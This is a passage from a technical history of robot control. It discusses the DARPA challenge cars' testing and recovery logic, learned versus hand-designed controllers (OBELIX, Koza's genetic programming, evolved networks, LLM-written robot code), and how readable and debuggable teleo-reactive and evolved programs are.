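Stanley may have won the race because of its learned parts. Thrun and colleagues estimated that without the camera module, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, possibly longer than Sandstorm took. They credited both machine learning and extensive testing for the victory. But people had decided what each learned part could affect and had written the path planner and the steering rule by hand.

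### Testing the whole car

The Stanford team measured reliability by the average distance between "catastrophic failures", in which the safety driver had to take over. This distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005. Stanley had no such failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event, and by then it had driven more than 1,200 miles by itself. The team stopped changing the software well before the race.

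That is an impressive improvement, but 418 miles is only about three times the length of the course. A car that fails at random every 139 miles on average would have only a 39% chance of finishing a 132-mile race, yet it would still have a 5% chance of driving 418 miles without a failure.

The race did expose a new fault. Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, mostly between miles 22 and 35. The late data got the wrong timestamps, so the map showed obstacles where there were none. Stanley swerved noticeably four times and once drove briefly onto the bank beside the road. There was nothing there to hit, so the car lost only time. The health monitor could restart a dead sensor, but these stalls ended within about a second.

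Carnegie Mellon's preparations for 2007 were larger and more formal. Boss drove itself more than 3,000 km over 16 months. Between February and October 2007, the team spent 65 days testing the complete system against a playbook of more than 250 driving situations, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed intersection. Repeating these tests showed whether a change to one module had made the car behave worse elsewhere.

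The team also ran endurance tests of at least six hours or 60 miles. One test revealed that a 2 mm gash in a wire was causing an intermittent short circuit, which could shut off all the car's electrical power and which the team could not have found by reading the source code.

### How Boss took its turn

Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, divided its decisions among three layers. A mission planner compared routes to the next checkpoint, a behaviour layer handled traffic rules and recovery, and a motion planner found a path the car could drive. The behaviour layer distinguished between roads, intersections and open "zones" such as parking lots, so its rules could be specific to each.

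At an intersection with several stop signs, the first car to arrive goes first. Boss's sensors sometimes lost a car for a moment or registered one car as several objects, so the engineers had the program monitor places instead of tracking each car. The program drew a polygon around each stop line, reaching 3 metres back along the lane with an extra metre of margin, and recorded when any front bumper first entered it. It handled Boss's own bumper the same way, then sorted the occupied polygons by arrival time.

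The program subtracted about half a second from the arrival times of cars on the right and added about half a second to those of cars on the left, so that Boss would yield to the right when cars arrived almost together. If a car on the left arrived at 9.7 seconds, Boss at 10.0 and a car on the right at 10.3, the adjusted times would be 10.2, 10.0 and 9.8, reversing the actual order. With larger polygons, the program handled noisy positions better but was more likely to treat two cars in a row as one.

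To cross moving traffic, Boss required a gap of

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{action}} + T_{\text{delay}} + T_{\text{spacing}},$$

the time to cross, plus the system's maximum delay, plus a safety margin. If these came to 5, 0.5 and 1 seconds, for example, Boss would need 6.5 seconds. A car 80 metres away at 30 mph arrives in 6 seconds, so Boss would wait. The gap also had to stay open for a full second before Boss moved, in case the sensors had briefly lost an approaching car.

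### What Boss did when stuck

The engineers assumed that parts of their system would fail in ways they hadn't foreseen, so they built a recovery program that could respond to a failure without diagnosing it. The program gave the motion planner a series of new destinations, starting with easy ones nearby and moving on to riskier ones.

If Boss got stuck in a lane, it first aimed for a point about 20 metres ahead, then for points further on, up to about 40 metres. If none worked, it backed up 10 metres to look at the obstruction from a different angle. If a second round of attempts also failed, it made a U-turn or, on a one-way road, dropped the requirement to stay near its lane. It used different recovery sequences at intersections and in parking lots. As a last resort, a separate program sent the car to a random point nearby if it had moved less than a metre in the past five minutes.

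Boss used a counter to avoid repeating the same recovery attempt. Each failure raised the recovery level by one. After a success, Boss returned to normal driving, but the program kept the old level and continued from there at the next failure. Shakey's programmers had used a cruder counter for the same problem.

*Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009), a later article about Boss, attributes an essential part of the car's success to its handling of abnormal situations and system glitches.

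Urmson and colleagues likewise call this robustness a key element of winning. It depended on numbers the engineers had chosen largely by experiment. For example, the software declared a failure if the car did not move 10 metres within 90 seconds.

### A blocked lane in Junior

Stanford's 2007 car, Junior, finished second, with an adjusted time of 4 hours and 29 minutes. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) lists 27 processes running on the car's two computers. A finite-state machine with 13 states switched the car between driving modes. *Situational reasoning for road driving in an urban environment* describes the state machine in Caltech's entry, Alice. That state machine failed in qualifying, which later led to a formal proof.

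Suppose a broken-down truck blocks Junior's lane. Junior is in the state FORWARD_DRIVE, and its planner finds no way past within the lane. The car stops, and a "stuckness detector" starts timing the wait. What happens next depends on the road:

| State | When Junior enters it | What Junior does |
|---|---|---|
| CROSS_DIVIDER | The wait has run out | Lets oncoming traffic pass, then drives around the truck across the yellow line |
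| UTURN_STOP, UTURN_DRIVE | The opposite lane is blocked too | Stops, turns around and takes another route |
| BAD_RNDF | Crossing fails on a one-lane, one-way road | Ignores the mapped lane and searches for any drivable path to the next map point |
| TRAFFIC_JAM | Junior still makes no progress | Searches for any path to a point 20 metres further along its route |
| ESCAPE | A more extreme measure is necessary | Heads for any mapped route more than 20 metres away |

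When one of these manoeuvres succeeds, Junior returns to normal driving. After a U-turn, it also needs a new route. Junior's route planner had already calculated the cost of reaching the checkpoint from every place on the map:

$$V(x) = \min_u \Big[c(x,u) + \sum_y p(y \mid x,u)\,V(y)\Big].$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected cost from place $x$, $c(x,u)$ is the cost of action $u$, mostly its driving time, and $p(y \mid x,u)$ is the probability that the action leads to place $y$. Junior marks the road as blocked and recalculates these values, and the lowest-cost action at its current position then leads along the detour. The result covers every place on the map, so it is a small universal plan of the kind Schoppers proposed.

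On a dirt road, Junior was blocked when the robot ahead and the car following that robot stopped. Junior waited, then tried CROSS_DIVIDER, but there was too little room beside the bank. It then switched to BAD_RNDF and kept repositioning itself until the other vehicles moved. At the entrance to a parking area, Junior successfully used CROSS_DIVIDER to get past a disabled robot.

Junior's last-resort recovery behaviour no longer obeys traffic rules, which may be acceptable on a closed course but not in a city. The race tested recovery less than it might have, because DARPA repeatedly paused the cars when traffic jammed. Montemerlo and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether Junior would have acted sensibly in lasting congestion.

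### Talos and Skynet

Midway through the race, Talos, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Cornell University's Skynet collided at low speed. MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007) reports that Skynet had stopped in the road and that Talos, approaching from behind, classified it as a stationary object and passed it. As Talos curved back into the lane, Skynet moved forward and hit it. Neither car suffered severe damage, and both finished.

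The two teams then combined their cars' logs to trace the events. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) places the root causes in the design of both systems. Between them, the systems had trouble matching sensor readings to objects, which could hide a slow-moving car or create a phantom obstacle. They also failed to anticipate what the other car would do, and their planners put too much weight on lane position compared with distance from other vehicles.

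Each decision makes sense by itself. A car should pass a parked vehicle and return promptly to its lane, and a car that has stopped should continue when its way seems clear. The trouble came when both happened at the same time. Making Talos wait longer behind stopped cars would not have been enough, since a robot that always waits gets stuck behind a disabled one. Junior had the same difficulty when it pulled up beside a car waiting at a stop sign, as if that car were parked.

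### What code and logs could reveal

Both Stanford and Carnegie Mellon recorded the messages passing between modules and could replay them. Electronic Design's *Boss Collects 2 Million Paycheck DARPA Urban Challenge* describes how animations of these records helped Boss's team understand what the car had detected and why it responded as it did. The engineers could then change the troublesome behaviour and leave the rest alone. But replay can't fully test such a change, because if the new program brakes earlier, the recording still contains what the sensors detected when the car drove on.

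One of Junior's mistakes could be traced to specific distance settings. Junior turned left in front of a robot travelling at 20 mph, leaving so small a gap that officials paused the other vehicle. According to the logs, Junior had detected the robot but calculated that the gap was sufficient. The team had lowered the required distances after Junior proved too cautious in qualifying. Everyone on the team could read the new values before the race, but reading them didn't reveal that they were too small for faster traffic.

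Other failures had causes outside the driving software. In 2005, Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander started ahead of Stanley and led on the road until mile 101.5, but its engine was losing power. The cause was unknown until 2017, when former team members found a faulty electronic filter between the engine's control module and its fuel injectors.

### From written rules to learned planners

Stanley's engineers used machine learning mainly for perception and a few numerical settings. Driving companies have since used it to choose the car's path as well. Tesla said that version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which it released widely in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ with a neural network trained on video clips. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that Thrun had led, said in December 2025 that learned models generate the car's path and a separate onboard layer checks it.

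## How much the designer supplied in advance

Stanley's engineers wrote most of its driving software and used data to set a few of the numbers, whereas Koza wanted people to supply little more than a measure of success. But every search depends on human choices about what the robot can sense, what it can do and how its attempts are scored. If a learned or evolved controller works well, those choices may be part of the reason, and the early researchers disagreed about how much they contributed. Much of the argument concerned two tasks, pushing a box and following a wall.

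### A robot that learned to push boxes

Koza and Rice took their box-moving task from an experiment on a physical robot. In 1991, Mahadevan and Connell, both at IBM, trained a wheeled robot called OBELIX to find cardboard boxes and push them across a cluttered laboratory. Like Herbert, which Connell had built earlier, OBELIX had a subsumption architecture, but it learned the content of each behaviour by trial and error.

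The robot had eight sonars. Each set one bit when an object was 23 to 46 cm away and another when an object was 46 to 76 cm away. A BUMP bit came on when something was right against the front of the robot, and a STUCK bit came on when the drive motors were straining. These 18 bits allow $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ states. In each one, the robot had to choose among five actions: moving forward, or turning left or right by 22° or 45°.

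OBELIX learned by *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value $Q(x,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $x$. After each action, which earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $y$, the program updates its estimate:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \beta\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(y,b) - Q(x,a)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.9, the old estimate is 0 and the best action in the new state has a value of 2. If the robot earns a reward of 1, the new estimate is $0.5 \times (1 + 1.8) = 1.4$. The robot took the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

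A training run lasted only 2,000 steps, so the robot could visit less than 1% of the possible states. It had to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, and people had to define "similar". In the first of two methods, Mahadevan and Connell merged neighbouring sonar bits, which left 9 bits and 512 states. They gave BUMP and STUCK a weight of 5, the near bits 2 and the far bits 1, and counted two states as similar if the weights of their differing bits totalled 2 or less. What the robot learned could therefore transfer between states that differed in one near bit, but never between touching a box and not touching it. The second method grouped states statistically, though people still had to tune its thresholds.

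Mahadevan and Connell also divided the task into three behaviours. They decided when each one applied, which took priority and what would earn a reward:

| Behaviour, highest priority first | When it applies | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting unstuck | While the robot is stalled and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for moving forward again | −3 for staying stalled |
| Pushing | During contact with a box and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for moving forward in contact | −3 for losing contact |
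| Finding | Always | +3 for moving forward and detecting something close ahead | −1 for moving forward and detecting nothing close |

They tested the value of this structure by training a single behaviour for the whole task, with a reward of 1 for pushing a box and 0 for everything else. Over 2,000 steps, the divided controller pushed a box for 65 steps with the first learning method and 72 with the second, compared with 27 and 35 for the single behaviour. Dividing the task by hand therefore at least doubled the pushing, although the divided version also received rewards much more often. Even the best controller pushed a box for under 4% of the run, partly because sonar detects boxes poorly.

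The learned box finder did much better than random actions but not as well as a hand-written program. Random actions were already quite effective at getting the robot unstuck, so success at that behaviour is little evidence of how well the learning method works. Mahadevan and Connell had first tried the single behaviour without success, and turned to the layered design because a physical robot can run only a limited number of trials.

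### Thirteen decisions and five steps

In their 1992 paper, Koza and Rice listed 13 decisions that people had made in this experiment before the learning began. One was to reduce the number of states from 262,144 to 512, though this applied only to the first learning method. They contrasted the list with the five steps of preparing for genetic programming, in which the user chooses the terminals, the functions, the fitness measure, the settings for the run (such as population size), and the rule for stopping and picking a result.

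The two counts are hard to compare because one preparatory step can contain many decisions. To choose the functions and terminals for the box-moving program, Koza and Rice had to decide which sensor readings it could use, how far each motor action would move the robot and which tests it could make. They included tests for whether the robot had bumped into something or was stuck, which correspond to OBELIX's two extra bits. The fitness measure also contained knowledge of the task, since it gave partial credit for moving the box closer to a wall.

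With genetic programming, the designer did not have to divide the task into finding, pushing and getting unstuck, rank these behaviours or define which states were similar. Those decisions had at least doubled OBELIX's pushing, so an evolved program that succeeds without them is good evidence that the search is powerful.

However, version 1 of the box-moving experiment included a hand-made sensor that reported the shortest of the twelve sonar distances. To see what it contributed, suppose a program should turn left if anything is within 2 feet and otherwise move forward. With the extra sensor, called SS, the program needs five points:

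```
(IFLTE SS 2 TL MF)
```

Without it, the program has to test the sonars one after another, with a separate copy of the turning command for each:

```
(IFLTE S00 2 TL (IFLTE S01 2 TL ( ... (IFLTE S11 2 TL MF) ... )))
```

Each of the twelve tests adds four points and the final MF adds one, so the program grows to 49 points. A random search is much less likely to assemble it.

Version 2 lacked the shortest-distance sensor, and evolution still found a successful program. This supports Koza and Rice's claim that the method can work without such help. But the population was also four times as large, so we can't tell from the two versions how much extra searching the missing sensor caused.

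Koza and Rice could also run far more trials because their robot was simulated. Version 1 allowed up to about 32 million steps, compared with 2,000 for one OBELIX run. Some of what Mahadevan and Connell supplied by hand substituted for experience that a physical robot could not collect in a reasonable time.

### The wall follower and Toto

Koza modeled his earlier wall-following program on code that Maja Matarić had written for Toto, a physical robot in Brooks's group. Brooks (1992) objected in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* that Koza had chosen his primitives after studying this working code.

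The primitives included the sonar distances and the shortest of them, two preset distances (one for staying safe and one for following an edge), and ready-made commands for moving and turning. Evolution had to produce a program that combined these elements, but Matarić had already found that they were useful for following walls. The preset distances matter especially, because deciding how far from the wall the robot should drive solves part of the problem.

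The evolved program had 145 nodes, but that count excludes the computation inside the ready-made primitives, such as finding the shortest distance. Its task was also easier than that of Matarić's program, which had to control a physical robot. Koza's simulated robot had no physical size, and its sonars always returned accurate distances. Selection would not have favoured code for coping with bad readings, for example, because such code would have been useless in his simulation.

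Ebner and Zell later repeated Koza's experiment in *Evolving a behavior-based control architecture*. They wanted to run it on a full-sized service robot as well as in simulation, so they limited the population to 75 and the run to 50 generations. Koza had used a population of 1,000 and reached a solution in generation 57. In preliminary runs with Koza's original primitives, Ebner and Zell got no results.

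They then made the search easier by redesigning the primitives. They merged the robot's 24 sonars into six virtual sensors, each of which returned the shortest of four distances. The robot moved forward at a constant speed, so the program only had to choose between turning left, turning right and going straight. With these changes, 8 of 20 simulated runs produced a program that survived a five-minute test without a collision. The best score came from a program of only five nodes:

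```
(IFLTE FR FL TL TR)
```

The robot turns left if the nearest object to its front right is at least as close as the nearest object to its front left. Otherwise, it turns right. This keeps it near the middle of a corridor.

The rule is short because FR and FL already summarise eight sonars. Merging the sonars also makes the rule easier to find. Ebner and Zell's language had 12 terminals, which gives $12^4 = 20{,}736$ programs consisting of one IFLTE and four terminals. If all 24 sonars had been separate terminals, the language would have had 30 terminals and $30^4 = 810{,}000$ such programs, about 39 times as many. Few of these would have worked as well, because a single sonar can easily miss an object that one of its neighbours detects.

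Ebner and Zell also measured what evolution added by comparing it with random search. Each evolutionary run scored 3,750 programs, so they generated 3,750 programs at random from the same primitives. None succeeded, even though the primitives had made the problem much easier.

They had supplied knowledge through the fitness measure too. A robot that drives in tight circles can avoid walls forever, so their measure penalised turning more in one direction than the other. In most of the simulated runs, the score to be minimised was

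$$1 - D\,(1 - \sqrt{R}),$$

where $D$ is the fraction of the five minutes that the robot survived and $R$ is the amount of unbalanced turning, from 0 to 1. A robot that survives by circling constantly has $D = 1$ and $R = 1$, which gives it the worst possible score of 1. A robot that survives and balances its left and right turns scores 0.

### Whether networks avoid the designer's prejudices

Brooks criticized Koza's wall follower, but he also proposed evolving robot programs. They would be written in a high-level language called GEN, which a compiler would translate into his Behavior Language. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), Harvey, Husbands and Cliff of the University of Sussex argued against evolving such programs and wanted to evolve neural networks instead. They agreed that people would soon be unable to design complex robot controllers by hand, because the number of possible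 interactions between modules grows much faster than the number of modules.

Harvey and colleagues objected mainly that high-level primitives build in "the human designer's prejudices". If a designer supplies "follow the wall on the right" as a single action, evolution can change when the robot uses it but can't find a better way of following walls. They added that such primitives make it harder to improve programs gradually. Replacing "turn left" with "follow the wall" changes the robot's behaviour drastically, so few small changes to a good program may make it slightly better. Small changes to a network can have smaller effects. They also thought it easier to justify adding random noise inside a network than inside a high-level program, and found that noise appeared to help evolution by smoothing out differences in fitness.

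They objected more broadly to treating a controller as a program that computes motor outputs from sensor readings. They preferred to think of the robot and its surroundings as two systems that continuously disturb each other. Their networks therefore had feedback loops, which allowed activity to persist and change after an input had ended.

Harvey and colleagues reported that evolution did not need an enormous population to build useful behaviour from such small parts. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot with six touch sensors, using a population of 40 for 50 generations, or about 2,000 networks in all. The best controllers drove straight in open space and turned away from walls and pillars. The experiments show that low-level parts can be enough for a simple task, but they do not show that networks are better than programs, because they did not include evolved programs for comparison.

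Harvey and colleagues also made some choices about their networks in advance. They fixed the number of inputs and outputs, how each unit responds and the five speeds of each wheel. They included a "veto" connection, which lets one unit silence another, because biologists had found something similar in invertebrates. They scored the robot on how far it travelled from its starting point or how large an area its path enclosed. But they left the number of internal units and the connections to evolution, so they prescribed less of the controller's structure than designers who fix a network's layout and evolve only its weights.

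Genetic programmers could reply that programs don't have to use high-level primitives. Ebner and Zell saw it as an advantage of genetic programming that its functions can range from machine instructions to complete actions. Nordin and Banzhaf's Khepera programs, for example, were lists of simple arithmetic instructions with no built-in representation of a wall. Harvey and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the level of the primitives, which a designer can choose separately from whether to use a program or a network. Networks also depend on the inputs people select, and Rajabpour and colleagues have since examined how sparser observations affect neural policies.

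Even if the designer is free to choose any level, finding suitable primitives may take expert knowledge, as Matarić and Cliff pointed out. A set that is too simple can leave out the solution, and one that is too large can make the search hopeless. Ebner and Zell dealt with the second problem by merging sonars, which was sensible because they already knew that the nearest obstacle in each direction was what mattered.

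### Code that calls supplied functions

The same issue arose when language models began to write robot programs. An influential early system was *Code as Policies* (2022), by Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google. Its prompt contained example programs that showed the model which functions it could call. Some functions found named objects in a camera image, and others moved the robot. The model then wrote Python code for a new instruction. To place a block 10 cm to the left of a bowl, for example, the code could get the bowl's position, subtract 10 cm from one coordinate and call a function that moved the block there.

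In Koza's terms, people still supplied the functions and terminals. The model added knowledge of ordinary language, arithmetic and programming, which Koza's random search lacked. It could also write new functions when its code called for one that didn't exist, but these had to be built from the available sensing and movement functions. If no function measures weight, for example, the program can pick the lighter of two identical-looking boxes only if other functions offer an indirect way to find out. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that the available perception and control functions limited what their system could do.

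More recent experiments suggest that designers can also supply knowledge through the prompt. In Guo and colleagues' LunarLander comparison, the method that also gave the model hints about the task succeeded most often. All the evolved programs had the same inputs and engine commands, so these primitives can't explain the difference. The hints seemed to help, which qualifies Koza's hope that people would only have to define success. Testing Harvey and colleagues' claim about high-level primitives would instead require changing the functions while keeping the prompt and the model the same.

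Berenz and colleagues' experiment with the robot Pepper comes closer to that claim, because their coding agent could write Python beneath the high-level script. The agent put about half of the decision logic in Python when it had no expert guidelines, and a fifth when it did. Supplied primitives restrict a model less when it can write its own at a lower level, although the robot's sensors and motor commands still limit what it can do.

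A model can also supply the fitness measure, as in *MEMENTO*. People then have one less preparatory step to do by hand, but the model has learned from code and text that people wrote. This training can also introduce the prejudices that worried Harvey and colleagues, and they are harder to list than a set of 12 terminals.

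## Whether people could read and debug the programs

The primitives a designer supplies determine what a later reader has to know, because nobody can follow a rule that tests *clear-path* without knowing what *clear-path* computes. Even for a reader who knows the primitives, "readable" can mean several things. Understanding a rule means knowing when it applies and what it makes the robot do. Predicting the robot's behaviour over the next minute is harder, because the rules interact with one another and with the room. Debugging means finding the fault in a misbehaving robot's program and fixing it without causing another.

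The early controllers did not do equally well on all three. The comparison below is rough and relies mostly on what the builders reported, since hardly any of them tested the programs on readers.

| Controller | Understanding one part | Predicting behaviour over time | Finding and mending a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-R program | Easy, if the reader knows the tests | Fairly easy for one list, harder when programs call one another | Little text to search, but the robot may work despite the fault |
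| Subsumption network | Easy for one machine | Hard, because much of the behaviour is emergent | Easier in the newest layer than in an old one |
| Circuit compiled from goals | Easy in the goal rules, hard in the circuit | Depends on how the compiler combined the goals | Edit the rules and compile again |
| Fuzzy rules | Easy, unless tuning has blurred the labels | Hard when several rules fire at once | Easier in a short flat list than with parallel behaviours |
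| Evolved program | Often hard | Hard | Hard by hand; the designer can change the fitness measure and search again |
| Urban Challenge software | Manageable within a module | Hard | Often possible with logs and replay |

Debugging a program doesn't always require predicting what it will do. Nobody could have predicted every move of the cars in the Urban Challenge, but engineers with good logs could often trace a mistake to a particular module. A programmer who uses a goal compiler can also correct a rule without looking at the compiled circuit.

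### Reading part of an evolved program

Evolved programs have a reputation for being unreadable, but short pieces of them often yield to a little patience. Version 2 of Koza and Rice's box-moving experiment produced a program of 207 points, which includes this fragment:

```
(IFLTE S10 (IFBMP S10 S08) (MF0) S08)
```

S08 and S10 are two of the twelve sonar distances, and MF0 moves the robot forward. IFBMP runs its first branch if the robot has bumped into something and its second if it hasn't. There are therefore two cases to work through:

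- If the robot has bumped into something, the inner expression returns S10. IFLTE then compares S10 with itself, which always counts as "less than or equal", so the robot moves forward.
- If it hasn't, the inner expression returns S08. The robot moves forward if S10 is no greater than S08. Otherwise, it stays where it is and the fragment returns S08.

The whole fragment reduces to "go forward if bumped, or if sensor 10 reads no more than sensor 8". Another fragment, `(PROGN2 S02 S09)`, reads sensor 2, discards the result and returns the reading of sensor 9, so a reader can replace it with `S09`.

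These simplifications are correct, but they don't explain how the robot gets a box to the wall. For one thing, the first fragment returns a number as well as sometimes moving the robot, and the code around it may use that number. Suppose the fragment were the first part of a larger comparison:

```
(IFLTE fragment S09 (TR) (TL))
```

If the robot hasn't bumped into anything and S10, S08 and S09 read 5, 3 and 4 feet, the fragment returns 3. Because 3 is less than 4, the robot turns right. If S08 had read 4.5 feet, the robot would have turned left. The paraphrase about going forward leaves out this effect on which way the robot turns.

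The sonar readings also don't distinguish a box from a wall. "Sensor 10 reads no more than sensor 8" might be true because either the box or a wall is on one side of the robot. To know which, the reader needs the robot's position, which depends on everything it has done so far. A movement elsewhere in the tree can also change the readings, so two identical expressions may have different values in the same pass through the tree.

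The two fragments make up only 10 of the 207 points. As with Ginsberg's sensors, 20 independent yes-or-no tests would give about a million combinations of outcomes. A reader needs to group these cases under descriptions such as "looking for the box" and "pushing it", but the search does not favor programs whose parts match such descriptions. Martin found such a pattern in his evolved vision programs only by simplifying several of them.

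### A readable program that drops its drone

Short programs with meaningful names can mislead readers as well. Morales Illán (2016), in *Desarrollo automatizado de sistemas Teleo-Reactivos a partir de objetivos*, a doctoral thesis made up of papers he wrote with colleagues, includes a T-R program for a drone that should fly back to its starting point and land. With the wording slightly simplified, it is:

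```
drone-at-origin
  over-origin                       → land
  height between hMin and hMax      → follow-GPS
  height outside that range         → correct-height

correct-height
  height < hMin                     → go-up
  height > hMax                     → go-down

land
  on-ground                         → nil
  height > hMax                     → go-down
```

The drone would crash, even though every rule makes sense by itself and most readers would probably guess correctly what the program is for. Suppose that hMin is 10 metres, hMax is 50 metres and the drone arrives over its starting point at a height of 30 metres. The first rule activates *land*. The drone isn't on the ground and isn't above 50 metres, so neither condition in *land* is true, and the drone does nothing and falls.

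Below 10 metres, the *correct-height* rule should save the drone by making it go up. But the interpreter never reaches that rule, because *over-origin* comes first and is still true.

In Nilsson's terms, *land* isn't complete. Replacing its last condition with "True" fixes this by making the drone go down until it reaches the ground. The fault is harder to find than to fix, because the reader has to notice a case that no rule covers, and checking the rules one at a time won't reveal it.

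Morales Illán and his colleagues used this program to show how an ambiguous diagram can lead to faulty code. A single "go down" box in the diagram served both landing and height correction, with the condition "height > hMax" attached. The diagram did not make clear whether the condition applied to one purpose or both, and the faulty program follows one legitimate reading.

### Faults that robust programs hide

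The drone's fault would show up the first time it came home, but Nilsson described errors that can stay hidden for much longer. He considered T-R programs intuitive to write, but his group found them challenging to debug. Because T-R programs are designed to cope with an uncertain environment, they sometimes work rather well while they still contain errors. These errors may do no harm until a larger program calls the faulty one, and the larger program is then harder to debug.

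His *goto* program can illustrate the problem. Suppose a programmer measures the robot's heading from magnetic north but its course from the north of the map, and the two differ by 20°. When the program finds that heading and course agree, the robot is really facing 20° to the left of its goal. It sets off in that direction. As it moves, the direction of the goal changes, so the program keeps turning the robot, and the robot curves inwards until it arrives. For a goal at distance $d$, the length of this path is

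$$\frac{d}{\cos 20^\circ} \approx 1.06\,d.$$

A robot five metres from its goal therefore travels about 5.3 metres. Somebody who checks only whether it arrives will conclude that *goto* works, and even an observer who notices the slight curve may blame the wheels. A fixed plan to turn once and drive five metres is less robust, so the same error would leave the robot 1.7 metres from the goal and be obvious on the first run.

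Suppose *amble* uses the faulty *goto* in a room where a long bookcase runs parallel to the robot's route, half a metre to the left. The straight line to the goal is clear, so *amble* calls *goto*, and the robot curves left and hits the bookcase after less than two metres. The straight line to the goal is still clear, so *amble* keeps calling *goto* instead of choosing a way round, and the robot keeps pushing against the bookcase. A programmer would naturally suspect *clear-path* or *new-point*, because *goto* had passed all its tests on open floor.

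Feedback hides this fault because it corrects an error's effects without removing the cause. Boss's recovery program had the same drawback. To find such faults, engineers have to examine how the robot reached its goal as well as whether it did. In the *goto* example, the robot's recorded path would always curve to the same side, which random wheel slip would not explain.

### Experiments with human readers

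Few researchers in this tradition tested whether other people could understand their specifications. Morales Illán and his colleagues did so in two papers. They wanted a good way to diagram the requirements of a T-R system before writing its program, so they compared diagram languages. The 2015 paper compared KAOS and i*, two established languages for showing a system's goals and how smaller goals and tasks contribute to them. The 2016 paper compared i* with TRiStar, the team's extension of it.

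| | 2015 paper | 2016 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | KAOS and i* | i* and TRiStar |
| Readers analysed | 32 engineering students | 56 engineering students and 13 professional developers |
| Robots described | Tin collector, football player | Delivery drone, football player |
| Task | Answer true-or-false questions | Complete T-R program fragments to match a diagram |
| Measures | Share of correct answers | Share of correct answers, and that share divided by the minutes taken |
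| Main result | 65% correct with KAOS, 70% with i* | TRiStar better on both measures |

In both papers, each person read about two robots, one in each language. The pairing of robot and language varied between groups, so it was hard to mistake a difference between the robots for a difference between the languages.

The 2015 experiment started with 38 students, but the team excluded six under rules about age and previous experience. The remaining 32 did slightly better with i*, with a p-value of 0.100, which means a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if the languages were equally understandable. The team accepted this as significant at the 10% level but acknowledged that they had hoped for a stronger result. By the more usual 5% standard, the experiment didn't establish a difference.

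The scores were low in both languages, considering that guessing would get half of the true-or-false answers right on average, but the students had received only about 15 minutes of instruction. The individual questions are more informative than the averages. For the tin collector, almost everyone correctly answered a question about a condition that had to hold for a goal, and most did well on a question about priority alone. They did much worse on questions that combined conditions and priority. Morales Illán and his colleagues partly blamed the diagrams, which showed priority only by position, with the most important items furthest to the right. But T-R programs also require readers to combine conditions and priority, because they have to find the first condition that is true.

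TRiStar was meant to correct such weaknesses. It marks priority with short strokes across the links between a goal and its parts, and attaches each condition to a link rather than a task. In the drone's diagram, "height > hMax" could then apply to height correction without also applying to landing.

The 2016 paper compared TRiStar with i* in tests on two groups of students and on developers at SAES, a Spanish company that makes underwater acoustic systems. It reports the combined results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The effect was 0.64 for correct answers and 1.14 for correct answers per minute. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average TRiStar reader was more accurate than about 74% of i* readers and gave more correct answers per minute than about 87% of them. TRiStar raised the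 share of correct answers by between 4 and 14 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

The benefit was uneven, with effects on correct answers per minute ranging from 0.14 to 3.23 across the six combinations of group and robot. The hardest question concerned a rule whose condition is always true. Nobody who read the drone's i* diagram got it right, and many TRiStar readers got it wrong too. *land* lacks this kind of rule in the program that crashes, so people may have particular trouble with the rule that makes a T-R program complete.

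The experiments are good evidence that a diagram's notation affects how well people understand a T-R specification, although the team that designed TRiStar also ran the test. They are not evidence that T-R programs are easier to read than other controllers, because both papers compared diagrams only with other diagrams, not T-R code with a subsumption network, a C program or a set of fuzzy rules. Readers matched program fragments to a drawing or answered questions about it, but did not have to find a fault. Researchers could test debugging by timing how long people take to find the case that the drone program does not cover.

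Most of the developers in the 2016 paper said they preferred diagrams to reading T-R rules directly, which counts slightly against Nilsson's view that his language is intuitive. The team planned a further study to compare people who wrote T-R programs straight from a description with people who drew TRiStar diagrams first, with early detection of errors as one of the measures. Sánchez and colleagues also used diagrams when they added statecharts to T-R programs.

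### Reading today's policy programs

Papers on programmatic policies often infer that people can understand a policy from the form in which it is written. *Scheduling That Speaks* does this for programs that decide the order of jobs in a factory. It acknowledges that large programs are hard to understand, and limits its own to a depth of four. One of the programs contains just two tests and three possible actions. The first test chooses the rule "most work remaining first" if

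$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0.$$

The five quantities run from 0 to 1. $AM$ and $AO$ are the shares of machines and operations that are available, while $LD$, $JD$ and $ST$ measure how unevenly the work is spread over machines, jobs and operations. If all five are 0.5, the sum is 0.235 and the program puts the job with the most remaining work first. If $ST$ rises to 0.8, the sum falls to −0.317. The program then evaluates a second sum with different weights, which comes to 0.453, and switches to the job with the fewest remaining operations.

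Anyone with a calculator can trace this decision, which is an advantage over a large neural network, but predicting it without doing the arithmetic is harder. The paper explains the first test as choosing "most work remaining" when many operations are available and their lengths vary little. This explanation is reliable in clear cases. If $AO$ is 0.9 and $ST$ is 0.1, the sum is positive whatever the other quantities are. But if both are 0.5, the other three can make the sum positive or negative, so the explanation is no longer enough to predict the choice.

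The paper also used ChatGPT-4.1 to explain the program in ordinary language. The paper suggests checking that such an explanation mentions only quantities in the program and gets the sign of each weight right. An explanation could pass both checks and still mislead a reader about how the factory's schedule will develop over a day. Testing for this would require a study with people, which the paper leaves to future work.

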